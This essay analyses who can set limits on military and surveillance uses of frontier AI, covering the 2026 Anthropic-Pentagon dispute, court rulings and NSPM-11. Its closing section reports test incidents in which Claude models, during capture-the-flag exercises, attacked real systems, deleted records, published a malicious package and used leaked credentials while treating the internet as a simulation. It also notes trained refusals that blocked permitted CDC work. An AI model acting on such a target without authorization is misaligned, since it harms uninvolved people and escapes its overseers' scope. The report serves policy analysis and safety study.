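# Who can set limits on military and surveillance uses of frontier AI: the institutional capacity of governments and AI companies

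## What the dispute over military and surveillance uses of AI is about

Governments now use general-purpose AI models from private companies in military and intelligence work. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, can translate intercepted messages, plan a supply route, write software and search a database of phone locations. A government that buys the model to translate messages therefore also has a tool that can search phone locations. No settled institution currently decides which uses are off limits to the buyer.

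In the United States, the question became an open conflict in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon refused to accept any limit beyond the law. The day before the Pentagon's deadline, Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, asked whether the guardrails should come from the executive branch, private companies or Congress, which are still the main candidates.

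Much of the dispute was over a few words of contract language. A use restriction is a term in a contract or usage policy that forbids a customer from using a model in certain ways. A usage policy is the set of general rules a company publishes on how its models may be used, separate from the terms of any one contract. The Pentagon wants an "all lawful uses" standard in its contracts (its officials also write "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes"), which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Under that standard, the supplier adds no restrictions beyond existing law, and the government's own lawyers are the first to interpret that law.

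### Why a model is unlike an aircraft

For most of its history, the Pentagon either built its critical technology itself or tightly controlled its production, as Elly Rostoum points out in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. With a fighter aircraft, for example, the buyer writes a specification, a manufacturer builds to it, and the finished aircraft does a small number of things. A legislature that does not want the capability can refuse to pay for it. Nothing in the aircraft's design reflects the manufacturer's opinion about which missions are acceptable.

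A frontier model can perform many kinds of tasks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which national security agencies were already using Claude (Amodei, 2026). An acceptable use and a forbidden one are different prompts to the same product, so Congress cannot ban one and keep the other by striking an item from the budget.

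The shortage of skilled people also used to limit how much surveillance agencies could do, without any written rule. Rostoum gives the example of a National Security Agency linguist who knows all 22 Arabic dialects. Such a person would be so rare that the agency would reserve them for its most important targets, whereas a model can work through every dialect at once for little more than the cost of the computing.

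The supplier also shapes what the model will and will not do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that came out of the dispute, gives the clearest account of how. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three layers: it trains the model toward certain values and intentions, runs safeguards alongside the model that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and relies on customers' promise to follow its usage policy. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

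Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. A monitor in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy for Pentagon work had fewer prohibitions than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

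The two exceptions were terms in the usage policy that a customer had agreed to, not controls built into the software. The Pentagon had a stronger case about training, because Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into Claude that keep the model from performing some tasks, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* on myMotherLode.

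It is undisputed in the California case that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down once it is on the Pentagon's systems. To change anything, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone approves it for operations. The supplier therefore has influence before it delivers a model, and again with each new version.

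The buyer then has full possession of a model whose workings it cannot read. Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). The government also conceded that this is no more true of Claude than of any other company's model. Testers can give the model prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with a baseline, but they learn only about the situations they thought to try. For other situations, the buyer has to trust the people who trained the model.

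### What it takes to make a limit hold

Institutional capacity is the ability to set a limit and enforce it, and it has three parts. The legal framework is the authority to set the limit and rules clear enough to apply. The institutional tools are logs, audits, inspectors, penalties and other means of seeing what users do and stopping them. Experience means having trained people and procedures that have already been tried on a hard case.

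An actor can have one part and lack the others, as Anthropic did. It had a partial legal framework, since the companies through which the Pentagon got Claude had agreed to the usage policy. But it had almost no tools, because it could not see the prompts, and nobody had worked out what would happen in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The federal court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control apart from the usage policy itself. Even on the interpretation most favorable to Anthropic, calling a vendor for an exception is a weak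 procedure for wartime.

The government's rules also had gaps. An article in DefenseScoop (2026) argues that the United States is in a "policy vacuum" on military AI, relying on general Pentagon guidance about "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of statutes, and on contracts not designed to settle disputes over basic rules. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the arrangement "regulation by contract" and criticizes it on similar grounds. "Vacuum" is too strong, since statutes on surveillance and Pentagon rules on weapons do exist. But in this dispute a procurement office, whose expertise is in buying, had to settle what the state may do to its own citizens.

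Anyone who claims the right to set the limits, whether the executive, a company or Congress, has to pass on all three parts. They need both authority and the ability to see a breach, since authority alone is of little use and an actor without it can only complain about the breaches it sees.

### How the dispute unfolded

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for a long time nobody objected to the restrictions. While they were in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI got contracts with the same ceiling at around the same time. The Pentagon therefore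 never planned to depend on a single supplier.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every use restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of the restrictions.

The first was mass domestic surveillance, which roughly means monitoring or profiling people inside the country in bulk, without grounds to suspect each person. Amodei argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which take humans out of the loop entirely. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defense one day, but that current models are too unreliable to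 run them.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, in a memorandum requiring them to include an "any lawful use" term. That month US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the raid, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

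The raid matters to the dispute because an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Michael later cited the remark as a sign that the company would second-guess the military. Michael's account did not name the operation, but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic Over Who Controls Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic placed press reports in the court record that identify it as the Maduro raid. It is still unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, had a moral objection, or meant something else, and the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to settle the question. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any sanction, that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

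At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. This designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Two days after the meeting, Amodei publicly refused and said the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

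In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and forbade anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Sullivan records that the military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran, less than a day after the ban.

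The formal determination came on March 3, four days after the decision. Seventeen former national security officials later told the appeals court that this was "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It applied only to customers who use Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here."

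Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had invoked two different statutes. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The National Law Review explains that the statute behind that second designation does not require a hostile motive.

The Pentagon took more than six months to stop using Claude. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that an official told the BBC in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude had been part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official,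 told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

Palantir, the company that operates Maven, says that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, together with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), have replaced Anthropic's. Its technology chief said the change had not hampered operations, as Belfiore reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026). As a Pentagon contractor, Palantir would be unlikely to report problems publicly.

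OpenAI, one of the replacement suppliers, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as well as high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that at least sound like those it had refused from another supplier. The wording may differ in ways that matter. The Pentagon may also have objected less to the two limits than to a supplier insisting on them in public, which is close to what the California judge concluded.

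As of December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but a permanent injunction still blocked the broader designation and the agency actions tied to it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

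Anthropic still supplies other parts of the government. Its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 became available on Amazon's cloud for US government work around the start of December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Public-sector security teams can use it if they pass Anthropic's verification program, so the company still decides which government teams get access to that model.

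### Three answers and the facts they depend on

The executive branch holds that the government decides how to use AI within the law, and that a supplier may not add further limits. Michael said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", in remarks that Lawfare quoted. Anthropic holds that the military makes military decisions, but that a company may decline to supply its product for uses it considers unsafe or incompatible with democracy. A third position is that Congress should write the rules. Rozenshtein (2026) argued for this in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* a week before the ban, and described the existing process as "ad hoc haggling".

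Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about facts, and they are closer on principle than their language suggests. Michael appeals to Congress, Amodei complains that the law has not caught up, and OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the law already forbids. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is right, Anthropic's first exception adds no restriction or protection beyond existing law. Amodei holds that some mass surveillance is legal today. The two may mean different things by "mass surveillance", which could refer to tapping the phones of a whole city or to buying location records from a data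 broker and having a model profile everyone in them.

The two sides look closer on weapons, because Parnell also said the Pentagon does not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". They still have to settle how much human involvement is enough and whether current models are reliable enough to do the rest. Judging reliability draws on both Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail in testing and the Pentagon's knowledge of the conditions in which it would use them. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to do joint research on reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept.

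The dispute is also about whether the limits hinder the military. Hegseth called them a bid for "veto power" over operations, while Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had never held up the military's adoption of Claude. Outside the negotiations, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. This is decent evidence that the restrictions did little harm, but weaker evidence that they did any good, because nobody has tested a limit that has never obstructed anyone.

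The hardest thing to establish is whether anyone would notice if the military broke a limit on its use of AI. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the public sees even less. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, points out that classification prevents outsiders from getting the data they need for independent evaluation, and that the state secrets privilege can keep even failures from being examined in court. Any limit, whoever writes it, therefore depends on someone with access to the classified systems being willing and able to report violations.

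## The case for leaving the limits to the government and existing law

The executive branch argues that decisions about force belong to an elected government and its chain of command, that the law already limits those decisions, that a supplier adding its own rules gets a veto that voters did not give it, and that a military cannot depend on a tool that may refuse to work in a crisis. A person can accept some of these premises and reject others, and several critics of the Pentagon's conduct accept the first.

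### Who answers for the use of force

If a commander bombs the wrong building, citizens can in principle trace the order up to a president and vote that president's party out, but they can't vote out the chief executive of an AI company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this point in February when he said that new policies are for the president, Congress and the agencies to decide, and that letting a company set them "is not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, went further in a post quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, writing that technology deep inside the military must be under the "exclusive control of our duly elected/appointed leaders".

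Rozenshtein agrees with Michael here, although he wants Congress to write the rules and says he does not trust this administration to stay within the law. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. He asks readers to imagine a different administration in 2029 whose supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who sided with Anthropic would want that president to be free to drop the supplier. This example is a good test of the principle because readers can judge it without relying on their opinion of Trump and Hegseth.

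An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) compares AI companies to a mechanic who tunes a fighter jet but does not approve its flight path, and to a baker who supplies the mess hall but does not approve the rules of engagement. The comparison is weaker against the weapons exception, because Amodei's stated reason for it was that current models are too unreliable, and a mechanic should refuse to sign off on a jet whose engine is likely to fail. It works better against the surveillance exception, which depends mostly on what a free country should permit, a question on which an AI company has no special expertise.

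The F-35 comparison also assumes that a model is a finished tool. Uren (2026), in *Is Claude Too Woke For War?*, has some sympathy for Hegseth's position, but thinks much of the dispute came from different views of what Claude is. The Pentagon sees a tool, while Anthropic sees something closer to an entity that needs training and guidance to make good decisions. Uren notes that the military trains its people in military values, and that a machine meant to replace some of their judgment would need those values too. Deleting the supplier's values would therefore not be enough, because someone would have to decide what should replace them. The democratic argument implies that the government should make that decision, but does not show that the government knows how to carry it out.

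### Public law against private terms

Michael argued that the existing safeguards are sufficient. The country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", he said, and the Pentagon has had regulations on autonomy for years. These cover questions such as what a base may do when a drone swarm approaches too fast for a person to react. He still wanted the model to have safeguards ("We want guardrails," he said), but tuned for military work.

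Limits set in law have advantages over limits set in a contract. A statute applies no matter which company supplies the model, anyone can read it, and Congress can amend it, while a contract term lapses when the contract ends. But Michael treated two kinds of rule as one. Only Congress can change a surveillance statute, whereas most of the rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

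The objection to private terms is partly about who interprets them. Lewin complained that a company's terms of use "can change and are subject to interpretation". Statutes can also change and be interpreted differently, but courts have the last word on what they mean, while a supplier would normally be the first to interpret its own policy. Michael told Pirate Wires that he and Anthropic had gone through many scenarios, and that the company wanted to judge any case outside its terms itself. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled saying. This is a strong practical point, since no contract can list every case in advance.

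Anthropic's published usage policy was also easy for Michael to attack. Breaking Defense quoted passages that forbid "battlefield management applications" and tracking anyone's location, including foreigners', without their consent. An army that followed those rules could not do much. But Michael's complaint that a company cannot sell to the department and then keep it from doing "Department of War things" applies much more to the published policy than to the two exceptions still in dispute.

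### A tool that might refuse

Parnell called the demand for all lawful uses "simple" and "common-sense" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). He said it would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations" (PBS, *Anthropic cannot in good conscience accede to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*). Michael wondered what would happen if, in the next fight, the software went down or "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", leaving American troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). He took the worry to Hegseth, and said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model approved for classified settings.

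A refusal would do the most damage in missile defense, where there may be no time to work around it. Michael said the clash over autonomous weapons followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

Lewin wrote that the Pentagon could not trust a system that a private company "can switch off at any moment", but Anthropic could not switch off an installed Claude. Claude could more plausibly refuse a request because of its training, as the commercial version did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only retraining and testing can remove that kind of refusal, so a contract that permits every lawful use would not solve the problem. A model from a supplier with no red lines can also refuse or fail unexpectedly.

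### Supplier boundary control

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, turn this worry into a general theory. They use the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a military can in practice decide to do. The vendor needs no bad intentions and no formal authority for this to happen. They describe five ways it can come about:

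- **Policy injection:** the supplier builds use restrictions into the model or its terms of service.
- **Version drift:** an update changes what the model will do, or the kinds of errors it makes.
- **Withdrawal leverage:** the supplier can suspend, delay or reprice access, and both sides know this when they bargain.
- **Audit asymmetry:** the buyer cannot work out why the model refused a request or altered an answer.
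- **Normative drift:** staff gradually get used to what the model will and will not do, and stop asking for anything else.

Anthropic's restrictions were a clear case of policy injection, in which a supplier imposes its own policy on how a customer uses its model. Version drift was less of a danger because an installed Claude model did not change. The withdrawal came from the Pentagon rather than Anthropic. Audit asymmetry affected both sides, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts either.

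Wei and Shu's remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own a layer of software that chooses the model for each task, checks its output against the state's own rules and keeps the logs. Each model would return its answers in a common format, so that the state could switch suppliers without breaking the systems that use those answers. No output could set off a strike or an arrest without approval from an authorized person. They propose testing any such system by asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification.

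The paper contains no experiment. It presents a public version of a proprietary design whose mechanisms are secret, so nobody can check whether it would work. The Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude is better evidence, and it suggests that the military can replace a model over a budget year but not during a battle.

Replaceability is also compatible with limits. In Wei and Shu's design, the state writes red lines into its own software, sends doubtful cases to more senior reviewers and logs every human intervention. These controls go considerably further than a contract clause permitting all lawful uses. A government that took the dependence argument seriously would have to build them itself.

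### The January strategy memo

In the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, 2026, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It is unclear whether the under secretary met that deadline.

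To avoid lock-in, Hegseth told program managers to insist on modular systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can connect a new component without the original contractor's help. He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The two orders conflict slightly. Modular systems make it easier to leave a supplier, but a military that must always have the latest release depends heavily on whichever company has just made the best one. Thirty days is also a short time to find out how a new model fails.

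Hegseth openly acknowledged this trade, writing that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Read literally, that authority covers the department's regulations, which Michael cited a month later as a reason no supplier needed to add rules of its own.

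### NSPM-11, clause by clause

On June 5, 2026, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which extended the policy to every national security agency. The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies are to get the best models quickly and from many suppliers. The later parts bear on who sets limits.

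**Control of installed systems (section 2(c)).** Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Read narrowly, this bans remote off switches and would have changed little for Anthropic. The wording on preventing use could also cover a refusal that the supplier trained into the model, or perhaps a use restriction that a company could enforce in court. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions only disabling, degrading and modifying. How far the requirement extends will depend largely on the clauses that agencies write.

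Section 3(b) of Trump's memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes subcontractors, as Anthropic was through Palantir. An agency can terminate for convenience, which implies no fault, or for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably right, though the memorandum never mentions usage policies. It also doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether openly stating a restriction before signing a contract would count as an incident.

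Section 3(b) allows an agency head to grant a waiver to keep such a company as a supplier for up to a year when national security requires it, for example for an operational need or for testing. The head must personally report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but the section does not require a report to Congress. The waiver is a sensible precaution, and it also implies that the government may sometimes need a supplier it has decided to punish.

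Section 2(d) of the memorandum, on accountability, bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance. The surveillance clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too. Under section 7(c), nobody can go to court to enforce any part of the memorandum against the government.

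In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials take the memo more seriously than EPIC does. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees a government managing its dependence on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He thinks the memo's clause on control settles who runs an installed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change from Biden's policy, and his main doubt is whether this White House will follow its own text.

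### What the memorandum repealed

Section 3(f) rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its associated guidance. President Joe Biden issued NSM-25 on October 24, 2024 (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). NSM-25's specific limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied to AI in systems used for military and intelligence work.

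The framework barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also barred them from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status or replace humans in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing the estimates. For other "high-impact" uses, they had to follow minimum risk-management practices.

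The list contained no general ban on mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, so it would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic. It did show that the executive can write specific limits for itself when it wants to. But such limits are easy to change or remove. Deputies at the National Security Council could amend the framework at a meeting, and the next president removed it with one signature.

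### The follow-up policies

Trump ordered replacements. An updated directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by September 3, and new procurement processes and standard testing methods by October 3.

Little of this has become public. The weapons directive was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. It is also unclear whether the policy for national security systems exists yet. That policy matters most for replacing the Biden framework, because Trump told its drafters to stay as close as possible to the rules for civilian agencies. The lack of publications does not prove that deadlines were missed, because the annex is secret by design and agencies need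 to publish their testing methods only "where appropriate".

The visible changes are mostly organizational. The National Security Agency planned a new mission center for AI as part of a reorganization beginning in October, and the CIA set up an office to deal with technology companies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). On October 20 the Pentagon issued contract templates on AI, but these carry out an earlier order against "woke AI", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The White House rules on which the templates are based may require a vendor to disclose the filters and hidden instructions it adds to another company's model. That would help with audit asymmetry, but the rules do not bind national security systems.

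### Whether "lawful" is enough

The case depends on the law being an adequate limit, and this is its weakest premise. Rozenshtein points out that Congress wrote the surveillance statutes long before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. Michael's appeal to democracy is strongest where Congress has considered a practice and allowed it. It is weaker where Congress has never considered the practice, because the executive's own lawyers then decide what Congress's silence permits.

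Some of the rules that fill gaps in the law are also hard for outsiders to see. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it, to envision systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The document is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018, so voters cannot read the current rules and hold officials accountable for them. Congress may also find it harder to get information. Crowell & Moring reports that an executive order of November 20 requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to withhold communications that officials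 consider privileged.

Defenders of the executive's view argue that if the public finds a lawful military use unacceptable, the remedy is to change the law. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) makes the same argument from a more critical position. This is a fair answer to who should fix the law, but it doesn't justify going ahead with such a use before the law changes.

### The freedom not to sell

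Even if every premise holds, the argument does not justify everything the Pentagon did in February. A government may have sole authority over how it uses its tools, but it is not entitled to a tool that a company does not want to sell on those terms. The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied to Lewin, "OK, so don't renew their contract." Rozenshtein likewise writes that neither side "gets to conscript the other", and that Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can find another vendor.

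Ending a contract under NSPM-11 is mostly consistent with this, at least when the agency terminates for convenience. Threatening to compel supply, or trying to cut a company off from the military's other contractors, goes well beyond it. The dependence argument does not justify those steps. If other models can replace Claude, refusing to sell it does not give the company a veto. If they cannot, driving the company away weakens the military, and Horowitz asks what the United States gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

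Refusing a contract lets a company avoid taking part in a use it objects to, but it may do little to stop that use. By late February, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts allowing use for all lawful purposes, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

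## The case for limits set by AI companies

Anthropic claims only a right to decline to supply its product for certain uses, not a right to write the military's rules. Amodei gave several reasons for declining two such uses in the February 26 statement and elsewhere. These reasons don't all support the same limits, and some will apply for longer than others.

### Choosing customers and terms

In a market economy, a company normally decides whom it sells to and on what terms, and Rozenshtein accepts that Anthropic has this freedom. A group of former national security officials argued on constitutional grounds in an April 2026 court brief, excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that Anthropic may configure its products "as it sees fit for lawful uses", just as the Pentagon may refuse to contract with it.

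Amodei said the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors and promised to help it move to another provider. A week later he offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Anthropic had earlier cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up, by its own account, several hundred million dollars in revenue.

AI companies' limits are easiest to defend on the ground that a company is free to choose what it sells, because this holds even if the limits are foolish. But the same freedom gives the public very little protection, because it also allows the company to sell AI for mass surveillance.

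### What the maker knows about its product

Amodei argues for limits on AI weapons mainly on engineering grounds. "We don't want to sell something that we don't think is reliable," he told CBS News, adding that such a product could kill American troops or innocent people. Fortune (2026) reported that he attributed the unreliability to the "basic unpredictability" of current models. According to a study guide to one of his interviews, *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, he compared Anthropic to an aircraft manufacturer that tells customers the operating limits of its planes.

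The comparison suits weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic told the appeals court that Claude "cannot safely or reliably be used" for either purpose, as quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. But Amodei mostly fears surveillance that works, and a more accurate model would make that danger worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations and detects "pockets of disloyalty" before they grow.

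The reliability argument is also meant to apply only until models improve. Amodei says the company is "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, and it offered to help the Pentagon make models reliable enough for them.

### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

The public could not check Amodei's statement about reliability when he made it in February. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. One had happened in January, a month before Amodei's statement, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

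All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner had built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the exercises gave them access. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

One incident closely resembles a targeting error. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name matched its fictional target's. It recognized that the company was real, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It almost never questioned whether it had permission. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

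Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Researchers later showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real at about 1% of its actions.

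Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behavior barely changed. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped it from continuing on its original route. When the last thing the model had read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time, but this fell to 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

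These results support Amodei's caution about weapons. A weapon that picks its own targets must distinguish legitimate targets from bystanders and follow orders that a commander may have given hours earlier. Claude failed at the digital versions of both tasks. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but it continued the attack in most replays from that point.

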